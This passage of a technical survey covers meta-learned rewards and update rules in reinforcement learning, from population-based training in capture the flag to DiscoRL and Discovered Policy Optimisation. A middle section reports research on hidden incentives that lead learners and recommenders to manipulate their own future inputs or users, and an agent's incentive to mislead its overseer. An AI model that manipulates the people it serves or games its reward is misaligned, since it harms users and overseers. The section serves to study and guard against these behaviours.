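In *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues kept the learned motivation out of the reward. Their agent made half its choices from a table of estimated payoffs and half from a recurrent network trained across lifetimes. The table learned only from real payoffs, so a person could read the payoff the agent expected from each action separately from which actions the network favoured.

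The agent played bandits with ten options and 100 choices per lifetime. In its basic form, the network saw the agent's past choices but not the payoffs. It learned to encourage varied choices at first and later to favour whatever the agent had chosen most, much like a habit. The agent collected 87.7 on average, compared with 59.9 for an agent that chose at random half the time and 72.9 for one with a standard bonus for rarely tried options. When payoffs changed during a lifetime, the results were mixed, even though the network could now see the payoffs. With a 20% chance of change at each step, the learned reward did no better than the standard bonus, and at 50% it did worse than the half-random agent.

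### A walking robot

All of these experiments used games or fairly simple simulations. Some later bi-level methods start from a hand-written reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists LIRPG beside a 2020 method that learns how much weight to give a hand-written shaping reward. According to the survey, no theorem guarantees that the 2020 method leaves the best policy unchanged.

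Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints in 4,096 parallel simulations. The outer loop adjusted the reward to improve the policy's long-term performance, with a penalty for moving far from a hand-written reward that combined terms for speed, balance, smooth motion and joint safety. The reward function is needed only in simulation, so it can use information that the real robot lacks. In this case, it received a map of the ground around the robot, which was not available to the policy.

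After 1,000 rounds of training, the simulated robot trained on the learned reward could step forward, while one trained on the hand-written reward still had trouble keeping its balance. The finished policy also used about 12% less energy, as estimated from the joint torques. Lu and colleagues then transferred the policy to a real Unitree G1 robot without further training. The robot crossed a rubber floor, scattered garbage and soft pads without falling in 90% of trials, and they attribute the failures to the hardware.

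In five runs per task on four standard simulated robots, the method also learned faster and scored higher than LIRBO, an earlier bi-level method without such an anchor. The anchor helped mainly at the start. With initial penalty strengths of 20, 10 and 5, the scores after 1,000 steps were 103.6, 68.8 and 47.1 respectively, but the best later scores were all between 122 and 124.

Lu and colleagues write that staying close to the hand-written reward also preserves its interpretability. This is plausible early in training, but the penalty weakens as training continues. Their plots compare 12 aspects of the robot's movement, such as its posture and the symmetry of its gait, but don't show how far the final reward had moved from the hand-written one.

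### Reading a reward network

A person can read a learned reward in a small grid by plotting its value on every square, but this isn't possible when the inputs are images. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried standard tools for inspecting neural networks, such as saliency maps, which show which pixels most affect the network's output, and counterfactual inputs, which are images edited by hand to test a guess about what the network has learned.

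Michaud and colleagues trained their reward networks to imitate a known task reward, with no outer loop. This should be an easy case, because the learned reward can be compared with the correct one. In one grid, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block, which could be in either of two corners. The saliency map showed that the network's output depended little on where the goal had been before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 1 whenever no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. They tested this by editing the images. When they removed the goal altogether, the output was close to 1. When they showed two goals, one of which the agent had just reached, it was close to 0.

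The shortcut looked dangerous, so they trained an agent with it in a grid that had two goals. The agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. When the agent covered one goal, the other stayed visible and the reward was near 0. When both goals were visible, the reward was slightly negative. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than not reaching one. The network would fail badly in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

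In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward network relied most on the score display, where it detected when the digits changed. In Breakout it relied on the ball. Agents trained on either network earned about 40% as many points as agents trained on the true reward (712 compared with 1,746 in Seaquest, and 142 compared with 360 in Breakout), even though the ball seems a much more sensible basis for a reward.

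Michaud and colleagues concluded that these tools can show what changes a reward network's output but cannot predict what the agent will do. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the outputs but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may completely change the policy while changing only two outputs.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried to remove the irrelevant differences before plotting anything. Adding a potential, as in Ng and colleagues' theorem, never changes which policy is best. So they searched for the potential Φ that makes a reward r as simple as possible, for example by making the average of

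| r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

as small as possible. This favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere. In a 10-by-10 grid, they disguised a simple reward for reaching a goal by adding complicated potentials, and the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards that networks had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of behaviour. These stayed noisy, and the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in what the networks had learned.

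This method has a further problem with rewards produced by an outer loop. Jenner and Gleave point out that potentials can still make a task easier or harder to learn, and making the task easier to learn may be the whole purpose of LIRPG's reward. If the learned reward along the cleaning robot's route to the kitchen were a difference of potentials, the method would remove it and show a blank hallway. That picture would be accurate about the best policy but would hide why the robot learned the route quickly.

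A learned intrinsic reward also can't be checked against a correct answer, since it is supposed to differ from the task reward. If a saliency map highlights an odd part of the screen, that could be a flaw or a useful hint. The recurrent networks are even harder to inspect, because their output depends on the agent's history as well as the current image. For a fair test of readability, people would also need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses and how far it has trained.

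## Population-based training: evolved game rewards and a hidden incentive to change the users

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained agents to play a team video game. The agents' learned reward was much simpler than a neural network, consisting of 13 numbers, one for each kind of event in the game. The outer loop was population-based training, which requires only a way to tell which agents are doing better, not a meta-gradient.

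### Copying and altering

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a cycle that every agent in the population goes through. One version works like this:

1. The agent trains in the ordinary way with its own settings, for 1 to 10 million steps in the reinforcement learning experiments.
2. The system scores the agent, for example by its average return over the last ten episodes.
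3. If the agent is in the bottom 20%, it takes over the policy weights and the settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training.

The score can be anything a program can compute, even if it is not differentiable or differs from the quantity the agents train on. All the agents train at the same time, so the search takes no longer than one training run, but it uses many times the computation.

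A small example shows why copying helps. Two workers tried to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but each could only follow a proxy that ignored one of the coordinates. Working separately, each brought one coordinate to zero, left the other at 0.9 and scored about 0.4. When the weaker worker instead copied the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly altered its direction, the pair reached the maximum. Most of the improvement came from the copying.

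Selection therefore acts on whole policies as well as on settings. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues got the best results when they copied both. Copying both makes it harder to tell what a good reward contributed, because a reward can spread through a population by coming with a lucky policy, much as Ackley and Littman's animals passed on bad evaluations along with good action networks.

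In the same experiments, agents trained from the start with the population's final settings did worse than agents whose settings kept changing, so the adaptation itself helped. This check was missing for the self-tuning actor-critic.

The main weakness is greedy selection. Populations of ten or fewer tended to get stuck, while 20 to 40 agents gave consistent gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and that greedy selection does worse than these schedules. This resembles the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues measured. Greedy selection does not always do worse, however, since population-based training slightly outperformed a heavily tuned schedule in the 2017 translation experiment.

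### Thirteen weights for capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The maps vary from game to game, and the agents learn from the pixels on the screen and the game's points.

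Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. They acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, which gave them an effective horizon of about seven seconds in a five-minute game (4,500 steps). At the start of a game, the reward for winning was therefore discounted to almost nothing.

The researchers therefore gave each agent its own weights w for events during the game. The two loops had different objectives:

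inner loop: choose the policy to maximise E[ Σ γᵗ w(eventₜ) ]

outer loop: choose w to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins

The table lists the 13 events with the points that Quake awards by default. These points served as the hand-written reward in comparisons.

| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures the flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picks up the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
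| Returns the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags a player carrying a flag | 2 | not used | 0 |
| Tags a player without a flag | 1 | not used | 0 |

In the last column, the player tagged is the agent itself. The evolved weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, positive for events in the first two columns and negative for those in the third. Evolution changed a weight by 20% at a time, so it could never reverse a sign. So people chose which events counted and whether each was good or bad, and the outer loop set how much each one mattered.

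The population had 30 agents and trained for about 450,000 games. From time to time, the system paired two agents and used past results to estimate how likely a team of one was to beat a team of the other. If an agent's chances were too low, it copied the better agent's policy, reward weights and settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of changing. The agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again, which gave the inner learner time to adapt to its new reward.

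In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. The agents reacted faster (258 milliseconds against 559, by one measure) and tagged more accurately. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019, *Capture the Flag*) tested how much this mattered by training agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

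Two professional games testers also looked for weaknesses in the original agents. After 12 hours of practice, they won 25% of games on changing maps, but on one fixed map they won consistently after six hours by learning which routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. Selection had probably done little to remove this weakness, because the agents trained on changing maps against opponents that could not study them in this way.

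### What the evolved weights contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues compared two versions of the agent that differed only in their reward. The first used the Quake points and the second used evolved reward weights. In a game without opponents, in which two agents fetch flags together, the first scored 14 flags per match and the second scored 23. The full agent, which also had a network working at two speeds, scored 37, so on this test the network design added more than the evolved reward did.

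This test involves no defending, so it leaves out much of what the weights were for. The Quake points are only one possible hand-written reward, and they give nothing for events caused by an opponent. A designer who added a penalty for conceding a capture might have closed some of the gap. None of the versions compared used the final evolved weights throughout training, so it is unclear whether the reward had to change during training.

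The weights changed during training, and the researchers plotted three of the 13. Early on, agents had a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Towards the end, agents also spent more time defending their base, as you would expect from the larger penalty.

A short list like this is much easier to read than a reward network because each weight belongs to a named event that a spectator can see. Someone who learned that the penalty for conceding a capture had doubled could predict more defending and watch a few games to check. Zheng and colleagues' recurrent network, by contrast, might score the same capture differently depending on everything that had happened before. The list also shows that agents get no direct reward for following a teammate or waiting in the opponents'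 base, so an agent that does either must be doing it for its effect on the 13 listed events.

Rewards add up, so an agent that kept picking up the flag and losing it again could collect a lot of reward without winning. With the Quake points, six extra pickups are worth as much as one capture. A large pickup weight may help a beginner that cannot yet bring a flag home, but be harmful later. That could explain why the weight fell, although the paper does not test this. If agents did exploit the weight by repeating pickups, they would lose games, and selection would replace them.

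The agents' skill ratings rose throughout training, and there was no sign of the two loops undermining each other. Jaderberg and colleagues name greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations.

### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted outer loop

The evolved weights were useful because the outer loop evaluated whole games, while the inner learner optimised reward over a seven-second horizon. The same difference can cause problems when a designer has deliberately given the inner learner a short horizon.

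A system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that people become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that its own outputs cause. The learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would raise its score. The incentive stays hidden if the learner does not act on it, for instance because training never gives an action credit for later effects. Krueger et al. tested whether the incentive stays hidden when an outer loop selects among learners.

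Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, whatever the learner did last time. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Here the designer wants the learner to defect, because cooperating represents giving up reward now to improve future inputs.

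The inner learner used a policy gradient with a discount factor of 0, so it counted only the immediate reward. On its own, it almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training with 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. The outer loop was meant to tune the learning rate, and it scored each learner by its reward on the last step before selection. In large populations with frequent selection, the learners often ended up cooperating. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread.

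Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, which gave selection a horizon no longer than the inner learner's. This happened because a learner's current policy indicates what it did before. A habitual cooperator has usually just cooperated, so it gets 0, while a habitual defector gets −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and then drops to −0.5. Selection can therefore favour cooperation, because it compares different learners in situations created by their own earlier actions. The policy gradient instead compares two actions by one learner in the same situation, where defecting always earns more.

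Two further experiments separated this effect from that of a longer horizon. In the first, the outer loop was a policy gradient method that maximised the total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step, as expected if the longer horizon caused it.

The second used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. A learner that mostly repeats its previous action receives many rewards of 0 for cooperating and many of −0.5 for defecting, so it can overestimate the value of cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, and its value estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. This required starting the learner with its previous action set to "cooperate" and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the learner always came to defect.

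Krueger and colleagues built a similar test in which the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but if the second guess is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero next time and so easy to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error on average, but reduces the next one. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use this strategy, while large populations under selection often did.

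### How a learned reward could do the same

In these tests, the outer loop copied policies and tuned a learning rate but did not change the reward. An outer loop that changed the reward could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma learner receives a bonus η each time it cooperates. The short-sighted learner defects if η is below 0.5, with an average task reward of −0.5, and cooperates if η is above 0.5, with an average of 0. An outer loop that selects the bonus by long-run task reward will therefore choose one above 0.5. The inner learner still optimises only its immediate reward, but the bonus now rewards it immediately for an action whose benefit comes later.

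The reward for drinking in the 2009 search worked in the same way, except that its long-term effect was intended, whereas the designer did not want the one here. Making the inner learner short-sighted therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system will be short-sighted.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user visited, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. Users became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and each time a type of user was shown a type of article there, their interest in it grew a little. The audience would change under any recommender, so the experiment measured whether selection made it change more.

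The recommender was a small network trained to predict the current click. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 networks on separate copies of the site, once without selection and once with selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

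Selection probably had this effect because a uniform audience is easy to predict. A network whose audience has become uniform scores well, so its weights spread to other copies of the site, along with whatever behaviour made the audience uniform.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more anyway, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change in the users above 60% accuracy and less change below it, perhaps because weak networks could not exploit the opportunity to change users. The result also depended on how the simulated users worked, and held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and when the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

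### Context swapping and its limits

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the next learner to arrive receives the extra 1. Selection then favours the learner that received the extra reward over the one that cooperated.

In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

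On the news site, swapping did not clearly affect how much the users changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for the news site because its copies become different over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

The method also needs more copies of the environment than there are steps between selections. With 10 learners and 100 steps, each learner would visit each copy ten times and could benefit from its earlier actions. The copies must not influence one another. A company could divide its users into groups to serve as copies, but the groups would differ from the start, and people in different groups talk to each other.

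### From the toy result to real systems

The prisoner's dilemma learner has one adjustable number, and cooperating raises its reward at the next step. Changing people's interests takes much longer, and the effect is hard to separate from other influences. Selection in real systems may also be weak. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that an outer loop can exert much less pressure than gradient descent, which fits the finding that small populations and infrequent selection rarely led to cooperation.

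However, real systems have outer loops that people don't usually think of as population-based training. For example, engineers retrain a recommender, adjust its settings and keep the version with the best results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that this process might favour long-term manipulation even if each version learns only from short-term measures. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that the effective horizon of a repeatedly retrained recommender may be the longest one in any measure it optimises. A system trained on immediate clicks to predict whether people will still subscribe in a year would then have a one-year horizon. The paper adds that researchers have yet to study how strong this effect is in practice.

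Evidence from real platforms would be hard to interpret. *Characterizing Manipulation* points out that researchers would have to show that users had changed in harmful ways, and that people disagree about which changes are harmful.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the researchers behind the original tests, proposes training a language model on the prisoner's dilemma for immediate reward only. If the model still cooperated, the post would take this as fairly strong evidence that it is dangerous. But the test was designed for learning algorithms that start from scratch, and a language model's results are harder to interpret. It might cooperate because it imitates people, or defect because it has read the paper and recognises the test. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) speculates that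 a model trained only to predict the next word could also cooperate without any outer loop, if it had learned to reason that it should cooperate with future copies of itself.

Other remedies measure the influence on users or remove the incentive for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model of users on past data and uses it to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change their preferences. The designer can then penalise shifts that go well beyond those considered safe, such as the shifts that would happen without the recommender. The method worked in simulation, but it depends on an accurate model of users and a judgement about which shifts are safe.

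*MONA* (2025) trains a short-sighted agent whose reward for each action combines the immediate result with an overseer's approval, which takes likely future effects into account. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. The proof covers only the agent's own training objective. If a company trained ten such agents and kept the one that earned the most over a year, it would be selecting for the later effects that their training had left out.

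## Discovered update rules: from FRODO to DiscoRL

Most of the outer loops described so far changed the agent's reward or how it added up rewards. But people still wrote the update rule, the formula that turns experience into changes to the policy. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind began to let the outer loop learn more of that formula. By 2025, their DiscoRL system had found a rule that trained agents to higher Atari scores than earlier rules designed by people.

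### FRODO: a learned target

In an actor-critic agent, one number, the target G, determines most of the update:

change in θ ∝ (G − v(s)) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) + c (G − v(s)) ∇v(s)

The first part is the standard policy update, and the second moves the value estimate v(s) towards G at a rate set by c. G is normally a return, but FRODO, which Xu and colleagues built in 2020, computes it with a recurrent neural network.

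The network receives the rewards, the discount factors and the agent's value estimates for the states that follow. It also receives the probability of each action under the current policy and under the slightly older policy used to play the game. It processes these from the last step to the first, so later rewards can affect earlier targets. After the agent makes five updates with these targets, the outer loop scores it with an ordinary actor-critic objective and adjusts the network by meta-gradient, all within that agent's lifetime on one game.

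Some earlier systems used a network to produce the whole loss, the quantity that training reduces. Xu and colleagues expected it to be safer for the network to produce a target for the value estimate. Suppose the estimate is 2, the target is 5 and each update closes a tenth of the gap. The estimate moves to 2.3, then 2.57, and eventually settles at 5. A learned loss could instead push the estimate up by 0.3 at every update without limit. An agent that diverges in this way can't start over, because it has only one lifetime. On eight Atari games, the learned loss did poorly on every game, and the learned target was much more stable.

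A learned target can still run away, for example if the network always sets it one point above the current estimate. The consistency term that FRODO needed on Atari makes this less likely by tying the targets to real rewards:

Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Giving this term ten times the usual weight lowered the final scores, presumably because it left the network too little freedom.

FRODO was tested on Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling pellet and gets a reward only when the pellet lands. Each inner update used three steps of experience, and an agent that looks only three steps ahead cannot play perfectly. A good target therefore has to pass information back through the value estimates, as bootstrapping does. FRODO's network learned to do this, and the agent reached perfect play.

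On the 57 Atari games, FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but later overtook it. Training lasted 16 billion frames, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments on γ and λ.

### Learned Policy Gradient: predictions with no preset meaning

FRODO still used a value function, so people had decided that the agent should predict its return. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left that choice to the outer loop too. The agent outputs a policy and a prediction vector y(s), which consists of 30 numbers that add up to one and have no meaning at the start.

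The update rule is a recurrent network called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). At each step it receives the reward, a signal for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the prediction vectors for the current and next states. It then outputs a number π̂, which strengthens or weakens the action, and a target ŷ for the prediction vector:

change in θ ∝ π̂ ∇ log π_θ(a | s) − α ∇D(y(s), ŷ)

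The first part is the ordinary policy gradient with π̂ in place of the return. D measures how far apart two distributions are, so the second part moves y(s) towards ŷ. LPG never receives the state or the action itself, so the same rule can train agents with completely different observations and controls.

This is hard to learn. Suppose the cleaning robot needs 50 steps to reach the kitchen and updates its policy every 20 steps, as the agents in this experiment did. The first 20 steps contain no reward, so LPG can strengthen the right moves in them only if the prediction vector at step 20 already indicates that a reward usually follows. The outer loop therefore has to find both a way to train the predictions and a way to use them, and neither is useful without the other.

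Oh and colleagues found meta-training very unstable and added several safeguards. They penalised large values of π̂ and ŷ, and favoured rules that kept the policy and the predictions from becoming too certain. They also chose a separate learning rate for each environment, because a shared rate might make updates too large in one environment and too small in another, which would push the rule in opposite directions. Training tended to become very unstable when they removed the penalty on large outputs, the term that kept predictions uncertain, or the separate learning rates. A variant with an ordinary value function trained stably without these safeguards but produced a worse rule.

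The researchers trained LPG on 15 small environments, mostly grid worlds with objects to collect. It outperformed A2C on most of them. To find out what the predictions meant, they fixed a policy in a new grid and let LPG train only the prediction vectors. Some of the 30 numbers in each vector became large near rewards, and these large values spread to nearby squares, much as they do in a value function. A small network could estimate the true values from these vectors almost as accurately as from a standard method's estimates. It could also recover the values for shorter horizons, which a single value estimate does not contain.

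Standard methods for learning values provably converge in small environments. LPG has no such guarantee, so its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. They did neither in the tests, where two sets of predictions with different random starting values ended up almost identical.

LPG learned only from toy environments, but it also worked on Atari games, where its agents beat human scores on 14 games. It still performed worse than A2C overall, but its results improved quickly as the number of training environments grew. Chain environments in which the first action determined a reward at the end were particularly useful for training.

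### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* article *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied the same idea to full-scale games. Each agent outputs a policy, a vector of 600 predictions with no preset meaning, further predictions for each possible action, and an ordinary value estimate. The update rule, which they call the meta-network, outputs targets for the policy and the predictions, and the agent trains to reduce its distance from them:

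loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + …

The dots stand for the remaining predictions, and π̂ is a full set of action probabilities. If the robot turns left and right equally often and the target is 70% left and 30% right, the update makes left turns more likely.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes two recurrent networks that give the meta-network two kinds of memory. One processes each batch of experience. The other keeps its memory across updates throughout the agent's lifetime, so the targets can depend on how training has gone.

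Meta-training starts with a randomly initialised meta-network and a large population of agents, each in its own environment. All the agents learn with this meta-network, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network by meta-gradient to improve their scores. Each agent trains for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaces it. Meta-training on 57 Atari games produced the first rule, Disco57. The second, Disco103, also used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. After meta-training, the rule's weights stay fixed while new agents learn with it.

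On Atari, new agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86, or 1,386% on the scale used for IMPALA and STACX. The IMPALA and STACX results were medians, so a direct comparison would be misleading. The outer loop had also found the rule on these same games.

Transfer to other games is therefore the stronger test. According to the *Nature* article, Disco57 did better on ProcGen than published methods, including MuZero, a leading algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model. Oh and colleagues also tested it on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), none of which was used to meta-train either rule. Disco103 did better than Disco57 on Crafter, reaching about human level.

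The article's ablations support the two main design choices. Removing either the new predictions or the ordinary value estimate made the rules perform worse. A rule discovered on simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari than one discovered on Atari. Using more environments, and more varied and complex ones, produced better rules.

Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to training three ordinary agents on each game. That is a small number of experiments to discover a new algorithm, although the meta-gradient made each step more computationally intensive.

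Several things kept meta-training stable. As in FRODO, the network produces targets rather than a loss. The *Nature* article describes a penalty on policy targets that lie too far from the agent's recent policy. Because agents are replaced at different times, the rule must always work for both new and experienced agents, and an agent damaged by an early version of the rule is eventually replaced. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) followed the DiscoRL procedure on a smaller scale, limiting the size of each agent's meta-gradient and rescaling it before averaging so that no single game could dominate. The DeepMind team also made every run exactly repeatable and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, since a meta-gradient through many updates would otherwise need far too much memory.

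### How much of the rule people understand

Oh and colleagues found that the 600 predictions contain information about when a large reward is coming and how random the agent's policy will soon be. An ordinary value function estimates only future reward, not the policy's future randomness. Information about randomness might help the rule distinguish situations in which the agent strongly favours one action from those in which it still chooses largely at random, though this is only a plausible interpretation.

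The analysis concerned Disco57, and Luo points out that nobody had examined how Disco103 uses its long-term memory. Luo tested this by interfering with the memory. In one experiment, agents played Catch with all rewards multiplied by a constant. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained good agents at every scale from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it trained good agents only at scales from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule work with very small rewards. It made no such difference in a simplified version of Breakout.

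Luo also copied the memory of an agent that had trained with very large rewards into a new agent with very small ones. The new agent scored 0.53 out of 1 if the memory could change afterwards, but only 0.02 if Luo kept restoring the copied version. Memory from an agent with the same reward scale worked well either way, with scores of 0.90 and 0.93.

Experiments like these show when the memory matters but not what it computes. Nobody can yet write Disco103 as an equation or predict the target it will set for unfamiliar experience. It is harder to interpret than a reward network plotted on a small grid because its targets depend on hundreds of predictions that acquire their meaning only during training.

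### A rule reduced to a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues tried to find an update rule that people could read. They kept most of PPO and used an outer loop to learn one small part of it.

PPO compares a new policy with the old one. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average. PPO and many related methods maximise

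rA − f(r, A)

averaged over the agent's experience. The first term rewards the agent for making good actions more likely. The second, the drift function f, discourages large changes. In PPO it removes any incentive to raise the probability of a good action, or lower that of a bad one, by more than a fixed proportion such as 20%.

A theory called mirror learning allows many other drift functions. If f is never negative, and both f and its slope are zero at r = 1, then each exact update improves the policy or leaves it equally good, and the policy converges to an optimal one. Real agents make only approximate updates, so the guarantee does not fully apply to them. But every such function gives an algorithm that is sound in theory, so an outer loop can search freely among them.

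Lu and colleagues represented f by a small neural network whose design enforced these conditions. They started it close to PPO's drift function and improved it with evolution strategies, judging each version by the final score of the agents it trained. The search used one simulated robot, Ant. The result, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), also did better than PPO on most of the other robots they tried. A version that started from scratch and trained on five robots did considerably worse.

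Because f has only two inputs, one picture shows the whole function. Two features stood out. LPO continues to favour promising actions beyond PPO's limit, but with a gradually weaker push. If an action looks bad, LPO reduces its probability only so far and then pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying it now and then. Lu and colleagues wrote a formula with both features and called the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

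f = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0

f = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6)) if A < 0

For an action with an advantage of 1, the calculated push to raise its probability is still 79% of its original strength when that probability has doubled, and 7% when it has grown fivefold. If the advantage is −1, the push lowers the probability until it reaches about 56% of its old value. Below that level, it raises the probability.

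DPO matched LPO on eight simulated robots, and both beat PPO on most of them, using settings originally tuned for PPO. LPO's network also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them to DPO's formula did not help, and Lu and colleagues suspect they were a side effect of the network's design. They caution that the rule may be partly suited to the particular PPO implementation they built on.

This success depended on a narrow search. LPO changes only how far a policy may move in one update and keeps the hand-designed task reward, return and value function. An outer loop with such a narrow search could not have discovered DiscoRL's new predictions.

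### Curiosity programs

Searching among programs is another way to get a readable result. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) searched for short programs that compute a curiosity reward, a bonus that leads an agent to explore. Each program could use at most seven building blocks, which included neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. An ordinary PPO agent then trained on the resulting reward.

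Removing duplicates and programs that could not work left about 52,000 candidates. The search tested half of these in a small grid world, where a program's score was the number of different squares the agent visited. To save time, it predicted each program's score from the building blocks the program used, tried the most promising programs first, and stopped runs that fell behind. The search took 13 GPU-days, a tiny fraction of the compute used to discover Disco103.

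The best program, FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state that followed. The reward is the difference between the network's predictions for the current state and the next one. Since the network learns to imitate the agent, FAST rewards the agent for moving between states in which it usually takes different actions. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of FAST. Alet and colleagues had difficulty working out what the other three did, even though they had only seven operations.

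A second search found a formula for combining the curiosity reward i with the task reward r:

combined reward = [ (1 + i − t/T) i + (t/T) r ] / (1 + i)

Here t is the agent's age and T is the length of its lifetime. The combined reward equals i at the start and is mostly r by the end. For example, with i = 0.1 and r = 1, it rises from 0.1 to 0.92.

The programs transferred well to tasks very different from the grid world. On the simulated robot Hopper, the 16 best programs scored between 589 and 651 on average, compared with 628 to 693 for three human-designed curiosity methods and 319 to 525 for constant or random bonuses. These ranges are one standard deviation wide. The results on Ant were similar. On Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm, the discovered programs did better than the human-designed methods. Each program had only two runs on the robots, so small differences mean little.

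FAST produces a reward, so an agent could exploit it. The cleaning robot might turn left on one side of a doorway and right on the other, and earn curiosity reward by going back and forth. The combining formula limits the damage, because the curiosity reward loses most of its weight by the end of the agent's life. A reader can see both the weakness and the protection in the formulas, without training an agent.

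### Networks, formulas and language models compared

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding the same learned component. The first is to train a neural network, usually by evolution strategies. The next two start from that trained network and either train a second network to imitate it or search automatically for a symbolic formula with similar outputs. The last is to have a language model write the component as code, test it and suggest improvements, starting from a standard algorithm.

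They tried these methods on LPO's drift function, on LPG, and on two learned optimisers, which decide how to change each weight of the agent's network. The simpler optimiser received only basic inputs such as recent gradients. The other, OPEN, received about 20 inputs, including how long training had lasted and whether parts of the network had stopped responding.

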